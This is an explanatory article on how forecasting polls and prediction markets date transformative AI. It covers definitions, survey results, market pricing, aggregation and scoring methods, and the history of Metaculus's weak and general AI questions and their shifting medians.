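# Crowd Forecasts and Prediction Markets on the Date of Transformative AI

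## How crowds and markets put a date on transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, but since about 2020 several websites have collected large numbers of forecasts. On some, such as Metaculus, users enter probabilities and software combines them. On others, such as Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold, users trade contracts on whether a stated event will happen. The results tend to reach the public as a single year by which the event has an estimated 50% chance of happening. Researchers, journalists and policy bodies quote these years widely, but a year means little without knowing which event it refers to.

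### Singularity, transformative AI, AGI

The idea of runaway machine intelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

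*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) popularised the name "singularity" for a point at which "our models must be discarded". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. AI was only one of his four routes to it; the others were computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. The singularity is hard to use in a forecasting question because a referee needs something definite to check, and the concept's central claim is that familiar measures stop working.

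"Transformative AI" is a later and more practical term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it to help the grant-maker Open Philanthropy decide what to fund. Besides the rough comparison with the two revolutions, Karnofsky gave a more detailed test, which a system passes by meeting any one of these conditions:

- It could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
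- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Transformative AI doesn't need the full range of human abilities. An AI that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough.

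Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, but that description doesn't specify how wide a range or which people. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. Neither named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no test is generally accepted. Musser wrote that month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago, but that by others it still lacks essential faculties.

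More evidence about the systems will not necessarily end this dispute. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compared the main proposed definitions of AGI and argued that they measure different quantities. Google DeepMind's scheme grades how well a system performs and over how broad a range. A group of thirty-three authors uses tests drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, with a well-educated adult as the standard. The researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills on new tasks. Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current chatbots are AGI because they beat an educated adult at many mental tasks against evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that it held only under the performance-based kind of definition.

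Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used another term, "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and defined it as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other surveys have used less demanding definitions. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked most of its respondents about machines that outdo the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. The wording that Karnofsky quoted in 2016 required only that machines carry out "most human professions" at the level of a typical human.

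### Why one date does not stand in for another

Some of these dates must follow a logical order. If event A cannot happen without event B, the probability that A has happened by any given date cannot be higher than the probability that B has, so A's 50% date cannot be earlier than B's. For example, the 50% date for "every task" cannot be earlier than the one for "over 90% of tasks", as long as the two questions otherwise match.

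People sometimes give inconsistent dates for closely related events. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should come at most a little later than high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap. Respondents to the second question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have pictured businesses adopting the machines, despite instructions not to. A reader who saw only the 2047 date would have a very different idea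 of what AI researchers expect from one who saw only the 2116 date.

A date for human-level machines also does not give a date for the singularity. Respondents to the same survey gave a median probability of 20% that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and 80% that it would do so within thirty.

Economists and computer scientists often misunderstand each other for a related reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted mostly by language models and checked by its human authors, distinguishes between the first existence of a capability, its wide deployment, and its measurable effects on society. A researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. In American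 manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. The gap could be much shorter for AI, because software spreads faster than electric motors did and very capable AI might help with its own deployment. But there could still be a gap, and most AGI questions concern only the capability.

### Polls and markets

In a forecasting poll, each user gives a probability distribution, which shows how likely they think the event is to have happened by each date. On Metaculus, users draw this as a curve over a range of dates and can usually leave some probability for later dates. The site combines the curves and later scores each user against what happened. Users compete for reputation rather than cash.

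A prediction market's probability comes from the price at which traders buy and sell a contract. For example, a contract might pay $1 if AGI, as defined by a written test, arrives before 2030, and sell for 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 20% expects to gain by betting the other way, which pushes the price down. The price settles where the two pressures balance, so 30 cents can be read as roughly a 30% chance. Each contract gives the probability for only one cut-off, so estimating a date takes several contracts. If contracts for 2030, 2035 and 2040 sell at 20, 45 and 60 cents, the probability reaches 50% between 2035 and 2040.

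This works best when the contract pays out soon. Sarma and colleagues note that distant questions tie up traders' money, and some arithmetic shows how much that can matter. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and that savings elsewhere earn 4% a year. A contract worth 50 cents on average in ten years' time is worth only about 34 cents today. The same goes for the opposite contract, which pays if the event does not happen. So at any price between 34 and 66 cents nobody gains by trading in either direction, and the price can sit anywhere in that band without anyone having a reason to correct it. (A site that pays interest on traders' stakes narrows the band.)

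AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* notes that a market cannot reward a correct forecast of an outcome that prevents the payout, and many people think human-level AI might lead to human extinction. A trader who gives AGI a 20% chance by the deadline, but expects half of those cases to leave nobody alive to collect, should pay only 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives in time.

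Polls don't lock up forecasters' money, but a score that arrives in twenty years is also a weak incentive. Poll results can also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely it was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second.

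### From five forecasts to one

Here are five invented forecasters, each with the dates by which they give the event a 25%, 50% and 75% chance.

| Forecaster | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Ben | 2029 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Chloe | 2031 | 2036 | 2045 |
| Dev | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 |
| Eva | 2045 | 2070 | 2120 |
| **Group median** | **2030** | **2036** | **2045** |

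Combining the forecasts by the median means taking the middle value in each column. This gives a group median date of 2036 and an interquartile range, from the 25% date to the 75% date, of 2030 to 2045. With five equally weighted forecasters, taking the middle of the five probabilities at each date gives the same answer.

Moving an extreme forecast further out does not change the median. If Eva moved her 50% date from 2070 to 2200, the group median would stay at 2036, whereas a plain average of the five dates would jump from 2042 to 2068. Using the median therefore protects the result against unserious forecasts and typing errors. It also hides real disagreement, because a reader who sees only "2036, with a range of 2030 to 2045" would not know that one forecaster's 50% date is 2070.

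Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves, so every respondent's answers affect the result. Suppose our five put the probability by 2045 at 90%, 80%, 75%, 55% and 25%. The middle value is 75% but the average is 65%, so averaging would push the group's 75% date well past 2045. This choice of method can account for some of the difference between a survey's date and a crowd's.

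In 2023, Metaculus staff described the community prediction, the figure the site displays, as a time-weighted median, in which recent forecasts count for more. Suppose Ana and Ben confirmed their forecasts this week and count fully, while the other three forecasts are months old and count for 0.4 each. The total weight is 3.2, and the halfway point of 1.6 now falls on Ben. The displayed median moves from 2036 to 2033 even though nobody has changed their forecast. A crowd's date can therefore shift because of news about AI or just because different people have been active recently.

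### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster with a long-run average above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

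Under this score, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who answers 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Answering 95% gives a better score if the event happens but a much worse one if it doesn't, so the expected score is worse, at 0.18.

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose 140 of 200 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster gives 150 of the events a 90% chance, and 135 of them happen, and gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 5 of them happen. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.09, because the forecasts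 separate likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters call this quality sharpness. Hard questions limit sharpness, and Metaculus's staff point out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score close to 0.25 if the questions are near coin-flips.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of dates. A date forecast implies a yes-or-no forecast for each possible cut-off, such as "it will have happened by the end of 2027". The CRPS is the average of these forecasts' Brier scores over all cut-offs in the question's range. Suppose the range has five cut-offs and the event happens during 2029.

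| By the end of | Happened? | Ida | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 2028 | No | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| 2029 | Yes | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| 2030 | Yes | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 2031 | Yes | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| **Average Brier score** | | **0.09** | **0.29** | **0.004** |

Ida's forecast is vague but scores reasonably well. Jon's is sharp but puts the event too early, which worsens his score at the first two cut-offs. Kim's is sharp and right. The score also depends on the range of years covered. If five more years were added in which everyone correctly answers 100%, Ida's score would fall from 0.09 to 0.045, even though she knows no more than before. A CRPS is therefore mainly useful for comparing forecasts on the same questions.

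### An event that happens once

Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts, and the arrival of transformative AI is a single event. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would "more probable than not" be built in the twentieth century, and none was. But if he meant a 60% chance, about four in ten such forecasts should fail, so this one failure doesn't show that he was poorly calibrated.

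Even ten forecasts reveal little about a forecaster's calibration. A calibrated forecaster who gives 80% to each of ten independent events will nearly always see at least six of them happen. A forecaster whose "80%" events happen only 65% of the time will also see at least six happen about three times in four. Telling the two apart with much confidence takes roughly a hundred questions. Each year that passes without AGI doesn't count as a new independent test, because the forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2029 all concern the same arrival and will all resolve "no" if it comes after 2029.

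The evidence about forecasters therefore has to come from other questions that have already resolved, and it is hard to decide which of those are relevant. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones, and that it is unclear whether to trust AI researchers or practised forecasters more. Metaculus's staff concede that a good record across questions on AI laws, funding and hardware does not guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question, and they call the choice of comparison set an open problem.

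Some resolved questions are closely related to transformative AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Less than three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. According to AGI Society, an internal OpenAI model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 still allows some chance of success by 2026, so this result alone does not show that the researchers were badly calibrated. But the survey covered 39 tasks, and luck would be a much less plausible explanation if several of them were achieved this early.

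## Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI"

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is one of the most quoted AI questions on Metaculus. Anthony, a user listed only by first name, opened it on 18 January 2020, and about 1,800 people have since forecast on it. People cite the result as a date for AGI, although "weakly general" here means only that one AI system can pass four particular tests.

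### What the system has to do

The question requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. The standard is that of the silver Loebner Prize, which a contest offered for the first chatbot that judges could not tell from a human. Nobody won it, and the contest last ran in 2019.
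- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense based on ambiguous pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the system has to work out that "it" is the trophy.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam. In 2016 that took 600 points out of 800. The system has to work from images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
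- Learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls alone, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system also has to be "unified", so a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player packaged together would not qualify. It should be able, for instance, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress while it plays a game.

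A system can qualify without a public demonstration of all four tests if its developers credibly state that it could pass them. If people disagree about whether it does, the question's author and two AI experts decide.

One system has to pass all four tests, so the question's 50% date cannot be earlier than the 50% date for the hardest test. Once the other three are no longer in doubt, further progress on them does not change the date.

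### Which tests AI had passed by 2026

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, posted that AI had met three of the four conditions, leaving only the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays the post, in which he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. This was a fair rough picture of what AI could do, but it was too generous a reading of the criteria, partly because he credited three different models.

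The evidence on the Turing test comes mainly from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a model, then decided which was the person. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a shy young person steeped in internet culture. Without those instructions, they picked it only 36% of the time. Longer conversations, or judges who knew the habits of chatbots, would have made the test harder. The Metaculus question doesn't set a pass rate for "reliably", so a referee could reasonably accept the result or ask for a stricter trial.

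GPT-3 is the weakest entry on the list. It came close to 90% on the original Winograd sentences, but models can get many of those right from word associations alone, so the question requires a robust version, such as WinoGrande, a much larger set of problems whose designers tried to remove such shortcuts. GPT-3 scored 78% on WinoGrande in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, both below the required 90%. Systems trained specially for WinoGrande passed 90%, but they were not general chatbots. Today's leading models would very probably pass too, although their developers have little reason to report a score on such an old test.

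GPT-4 scored 700 on the mathematics section of the SAT in 2023, above the required 600. The limit on training data is harder to meet. Practice SATs are all over the web, so a model trained on much of it was probably trained on more than ten of them, and developers seldom disclose enough for an outsider to check. Taken literally, this condition gets harder to meet as developers train on more text. Summaries of the question tend to omit it. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), which relays another of Mollick's posts, reduces the whole test to about 75% accuracy on the SAT, but the threshold is a percentile and covers only mathematics.

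Montezuma's Revenge was a famous obstacle in AI research long before it became an obstacle to resolving this question. The player explores an underground pyramid and often has to make a long series of exact moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback on whether it is making progress. DeepMind's 2015 system, which made the company famous by learning dozens of Atari games, scored zero on this one.

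In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat typical human scores on 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. But as Superinteressante's *Inteligência artificial aprende a jogar 57 jogos de Atari melhor que humanos* points out, it could excel at only one game at a time. It also could not hold a conversation or take an exam. Its training took tens of billions of frames of play, far more than the question's limit of 100 hours, which is about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second. A player can also beat the typical human score on Montezuma's Revenge without visiting every room.

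*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* nonetheless describes the Metaculus question as having been resolved "in spirit" since 2020, citing GPT-3 and Agent57. This is hard to accept, because GPT-3 could not see a game, Agent57 could not read, and the "unified" condition exists to rule out combining the achievements of separate systems. The essay is more useful for its account of trying games on Operator, an early OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. Its author, who became interested in computer-using agents because of the Metaculus question, found that Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours.

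General-purpose models have become much better at games since then. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for Astra with the benchmark's standard setup in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%. The same month, a hobbyist known as CozyBlaze got Astra to finish Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the run took 3,336 calls to software tools and cost $571 at list prices.

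A model that can finish Portal could probably get through 24 rooms of an Atari game, but an Atari run set up in the same way might not count. Astra received the position of the player's character as well as screenshots, while the Metaculus question allows only what is on the screen. CozyBlaze's software also paused the game whenever the model was thinking. Cutting the pauses reduced 24 hours of recording to about two hours, and the criteria do not make clear which figure counts toward the 100-hour limit.

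It is also unclear whether a model can "learn" Montezuma's Revenge if it read detailed walkthroughs of the game during training, as current models may well have. This is probably allowed, because the criteria limit how many SAT exams a system may have seen but set no such limit for the game. Access to walkthroughs makes the test much easier than people had in mind in 2020, when the difficulty lay in finding the route.

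The question was still open at the latest Metaculus reading, from the second half of 2026. By then, the obstacle was probably more a lack of documentation than a lack of ability. The question still needed either a qualifying run of the game by a system that also meets the other three conditions, or a statement from the system's developer covering all four.

### How the median moved

These are readings of the community prediction over the life of the question. Undated readings are in order of the number of forecasters, which grows over time.

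| Date of reading | Forecasters | Median | 25% to 75% dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | | about 2050 | |
| October 2022 | | 2028 | |
| 2023 | | January 2026 | |
| Undated | 1,523 | October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 |
| Undated | 1,554 | December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 |
| Undated | 1,663 | May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| Undated | 1,674 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
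| Late October 2025 | about 1,700 | October 2027 | |
| March 2026 | | April 2028 | |
| Between March 2026 and the last reading | about 1,700 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | about 1,800 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

Until 2023 the median date moved earlier as AI improved, as one would expect. It fell by more than two decades between early 2020 and October 2022, while language models went from a research curiosity to systems that could write and reason passably. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and later that year the technology news site The Decoder reported a median of January 2026.

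Then the date stopped getting closer. The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* recorded a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025 when it opened. At the end of October 2025, the median was 17 October 2027, and by March 2026 it had slipped by another six months. Mollick remarked that month that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. The difference is small, since the median in October 2022 was already in 2028, but the date was no earlier after three and a half years of very fast progress.

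A forecast date can move back like this without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI. A forecaster might be certain that a capable system already exists, but give each year a 30% chance that somebody produces the required evidence and the referees accept it. The chance that the question is still open after two years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the forecaster's median is about two years away. If a year passes without the question resolving, the median is still about two years away, so the displayed date has moved back by a year even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

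It is hard to tell how much of the real slide happened this way. Some forecasters may have read the criteria more closely as the date approached, and the displayed median also depends on who has been active recently. Metaculus lets users propose and vote on "key factors" behind a forecast, but these do little to explain the slide. In late October 2025, the two with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27, and a joke about an AI studying art in Vienna, with 22, while reliable AI agents that can carry out more than fifty steps had one vote.

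In the second half of 2026, the median moved about nine months earlier, from June 2028 to September 2027, and the 75% date moved from March 2032 to November 2029. Better models are a plausible explanation, since they make it easier for a hobbyist to produce the missing run. The forecast still responds to progress in AI, but partly because that progress changes the chance that someone will make the effort to attempt the game.

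### What the date is a forecast of

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Metaculus's question, whose requirements include a score of 600 on the SAT math section, was still open that month, with a median date in 2027. That date is therefore a poor guide to when these forecasters think AI will become "weakly general" in the ordinary sense.

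The crowd left a 25% chance that the question would still be open in November 2029. Few forecasters probably saw a one-in-four chance that AI would be unable to play an Atari game by then. More likely, they doubted whether anyone would run the test properly, whether a developer would vouch for the SAT condition, or whether the referees would ever rule. The date is therefore partly a forecast of people's interest in an old game, from which developers have little to gain. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived as a personal belief, but the claim does not settle the question because it does not address the four tests.

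The question could also resolve before AGI arrives. Apart from the Turing test, the conditions are narrow tasks, and a system could pass them all without being able to do an office job. Early critics of the question mostly worried that the date would come too soon to mean much. Some forecasters defended the Atari game for the same reason, arguing that it was the only one of the four tests in which the system had to learn something new, and that the question would have been even further from AGI without it. The Atari game did the most to make the question demanding in 2020, but it is now the condition that most reduces how informative the date is.

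The wording can distort other forecasts too. A companion Metaculus question concerns the number of months between the creation of a weak AGI and that of the first superintelligent AI. Its median was 28 months in the second half of 2026, down from 42 when the main question had 1,523 forecasters. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the crowd expects faster progress after weak AGI. If the count starts only when a system meets the four conditions, each month spent waiting for an Atari run shortens the interval by a month. For the same reason, adding the two medians to get a date for superintelligence would be a mistake, and it would also be poor statistics.

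### Why keep the old criteria?

The obvious remedy is to let a referee decide whether weak AGI has arrived in some broader sense. The Manifold market came close to this, since it was to resolve "yes" if, in retrospect, weak AGI had arrived by the end of 2025 and industry experts agreed. One trader refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased, and wanted a proper definition. Another put 500 units of Manifold's play money on "no", citing the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified system" requirements. The two interpreted the question differently, as the first took the outcome to depend on expert opinion and the second took the Metaculus criteria to apply.

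Dropping the definition altogether is worse. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that prediction a year later without a definition. Benaich is unusually willing to be graded, and the report graded its own ten predictions from the previous year, finding two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. It required a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. By that rule the Metaculus question is clearly still open, whatever one thinks of its Atari condition, but the rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027", which has no conditions.

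*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from the widely read science and forecasting blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". This is a fair warning to readers who look only at a headline. But without precise criteria, a forecast's meaning can shift after the fact, and then nobody can be shown to have been wrong.

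In early 2020, the crowd's median date for AI passing all four tests was about 2050. By 2025, systems had arguably met the standard on three of them, and a 2026 model could probably pass the fourth. The early forecast was almost certainly much too late. Fixed criteria make this judgment possible, because the tests are the same ones people were forecasting in 2020. If the question had asked about "human-like" AI, people could argue that the term's meaning had changed since then.

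Removing the Atari test now might let the question resolve quickly, but it would be unfair to anyone who correctly predicted that the test would delay resolution. It would also make the earlier forecasts useless as a record, because they were forecasts of a different event. A better option is to leave the old question unchanged and write new ones closer to the event that people care about. Metaculus has a stronger question on "general AI", with harder tests. Some contracts on other sites settle based on whether a company announces AGI, which is easy to check but lets the company define the term.

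## Metaculus's question on "general AI" and its swings

When people cite Metaculus's AGI date, they usually mean the harder question, on the first "general AI" system. It opened on 23 August 2020, seven months after the weak one, and about 1,900 people have forecast on it. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030, whereas four years earlier the median had been in 2057. Even a perfectly rational forecaster's dates can move a lot, so a swing of that size doesn't prove that the crowd is guessing.

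### The harder tests

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, reproduces an early version of the criteria. A single system has to do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio. The test is "adversarial", meaning that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
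- Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware. The example is a 1:8 model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979.
- Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to virology.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

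The system must also be unified, and the question can resolve in the same ways as the one on weakly general AI. It resolves to the date of the first public description of the system, and a company could have had the system for months by then.

The exam condition has since become easier. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the criteria as of March 2026, which require only the 90% average. The change is sensible, because MMLU's virology section contains so many faulty questions that a good virologist might not reach 75%, but it means the early forecasts were about a slightly harder event. It probably makes little difference to the date, since leading models reached about 90% on MMLU in 2024. APPS is also unlikely to remain an obstacle, since models now write most of the code at leading AI companies, although developers rarely report a score on it.

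The remaining requirements are the long Turing test and the car. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls the definition too strict in one way and too lax in another, and both criticisms seem right. It is too strict because robotics lags behind other AI, so a system could do remote office work or help with research well before it could build the car. The definition is also too lax because it doesn't test whether a system can pursue a long project or have a new scientific idea, so a system might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

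### From 2057 to 2030

The first two readings below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the March 2026 reading comes from Longterm Wiki. The others come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and related pages on the site.

| Date of reading | Forecasters | Median | 25% to 75% dates | Median's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
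| 2022 | | mid-2057 | | about 35 years |
| 2023 | | October 2031 | | about 8 years |
| Late 2024 | 1,437 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | about 7 years |
| Early 2025 | 1,499 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | about 5 years |
| Mid-2025 | 1,741 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | about 7 years |
| Late October 2025 | about 1,800 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | about 7½ years |
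| March 2026 | about 1,800 | September 2032 | | about 6½ years |
| Second half of 2026 | about 1,900 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | about 4 years |

By far the largest move came between 2022 and 2023, when the median fell by about 25 years. The Decoder thinks advances in language models were probably the reason, but the timing doesn't fit neatly. In the comments on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), the user gwern noticed that the median had moved later throughout 2021, despite good research progress that year, and then started moving earlier around December. The obvious possible causes, such as Google's language model PaLM, came out a few months later. Another commenter suggested early work on getting models to reason step by step as a cause, but thought the data were too noisy to date the reversal to a single month.

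The weak question's median followed a similar pattern, moving later and then earlier again. Commenters on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) put it at 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 by October 2021. By April 2022 it was back down to 2036. So its fall between early 2020 and October 2022 was much less steady than the endpoints alone suggest.

The general AI median moved later by more than three years during 2025, then moved most of the way back in 2026. Individual forecasters followed a similar path. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* collected dates from researchers who had published at least two forecasts for roughly the same milestone, the automation of most purely mental work. Several moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. FutureSearch loosely connects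 the 2026 shift to rapid progress at Anthropic.

Some of the movement may reflect a change in who was forecasting. Between the early and middle readings of 2025, the question gained 242 forecasters, an increase of 16%, and the median moved 27 months later. Basil Halperin raised the same possibility about the weak question in 2022, when its number of forecasters had grown by a quarter in a month.

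The people who forecast on this question, including newcomers, may also share a bias. 80,000 Hours suspects they are unusually interested in AI, which could make the whole series of forecasts too early. In Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of experts gave a much later median of 2050, though for a different milestone.

### When a swing counts against a forecast

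A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a forecaster who gives general AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but is sure of saying 60% next year, already has grounds for saying 60% and should say it now. The probability can move a long way, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from what the forecaster already knows. FutureSearch's author cites this rule and then admits to having a fair idea of which way the next update will go.

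A commenter on Leong's 2023 post, Gabe M, also tried to predict the direction of the general AI median by fitting a straight line to its history. The median had been getting earlier by about 5.5 years per year, and if this had continued, it would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the data since the start of 2022 gave 31 October 2023. At the end of October 2025, the median was still more than seven years away. If the trend had been reliable, forecasters could have extrapolated it themselves and moved straight to the earlier date.

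Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what news the forecaster received. They measured two things:

- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Going from 50% to 60% and back adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.
- **Uncertainty** is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain either way.

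For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof is short. If the probability changes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster knows p in advance, and q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something. If their forecasts move a lot over many questions and they end up no more certain, they are probably reacting to noise.

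For example, a forecaster might start at 50% and then read four reports on AI progress. Each is equally likely to be good or bad news, and each moves the probability up or down by 10 points. Movement is always 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, but the fall in uncertainty depends on how the reports turn out.

| Probability after four reports | Chance of ending there | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
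| 50% | 6 in 16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 30% or 70% | 8 in 16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10% or 90% | 2 in 16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | | **0.04** | **0.04** |

The averages match, as they should. But in 6 of the 16 cases, the forecaster changes the forecast four times and ends up where they began. Someone who saw only one of these paths might call the forecaster erratic, although every change was correct.

The Metaculus readings look much like that first row. The test requires converting the dates into probabilities for a fixed event, such as general AI arriving by the end of 2030. Drawing straight lines between the published 25%, 50% and 75% dates gives roughly 44% in late 2024, then 52%, 42% and 37% during 2025, and 51% in the second half of 2026. Total movement is about 0.04, and uncertainty has not fallen. The median swung by several years when these probabilities changed by 5 to 14 percentage points,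 because the crowd's forecast is spread over such a long period that a small change in probability moves the median a long way.

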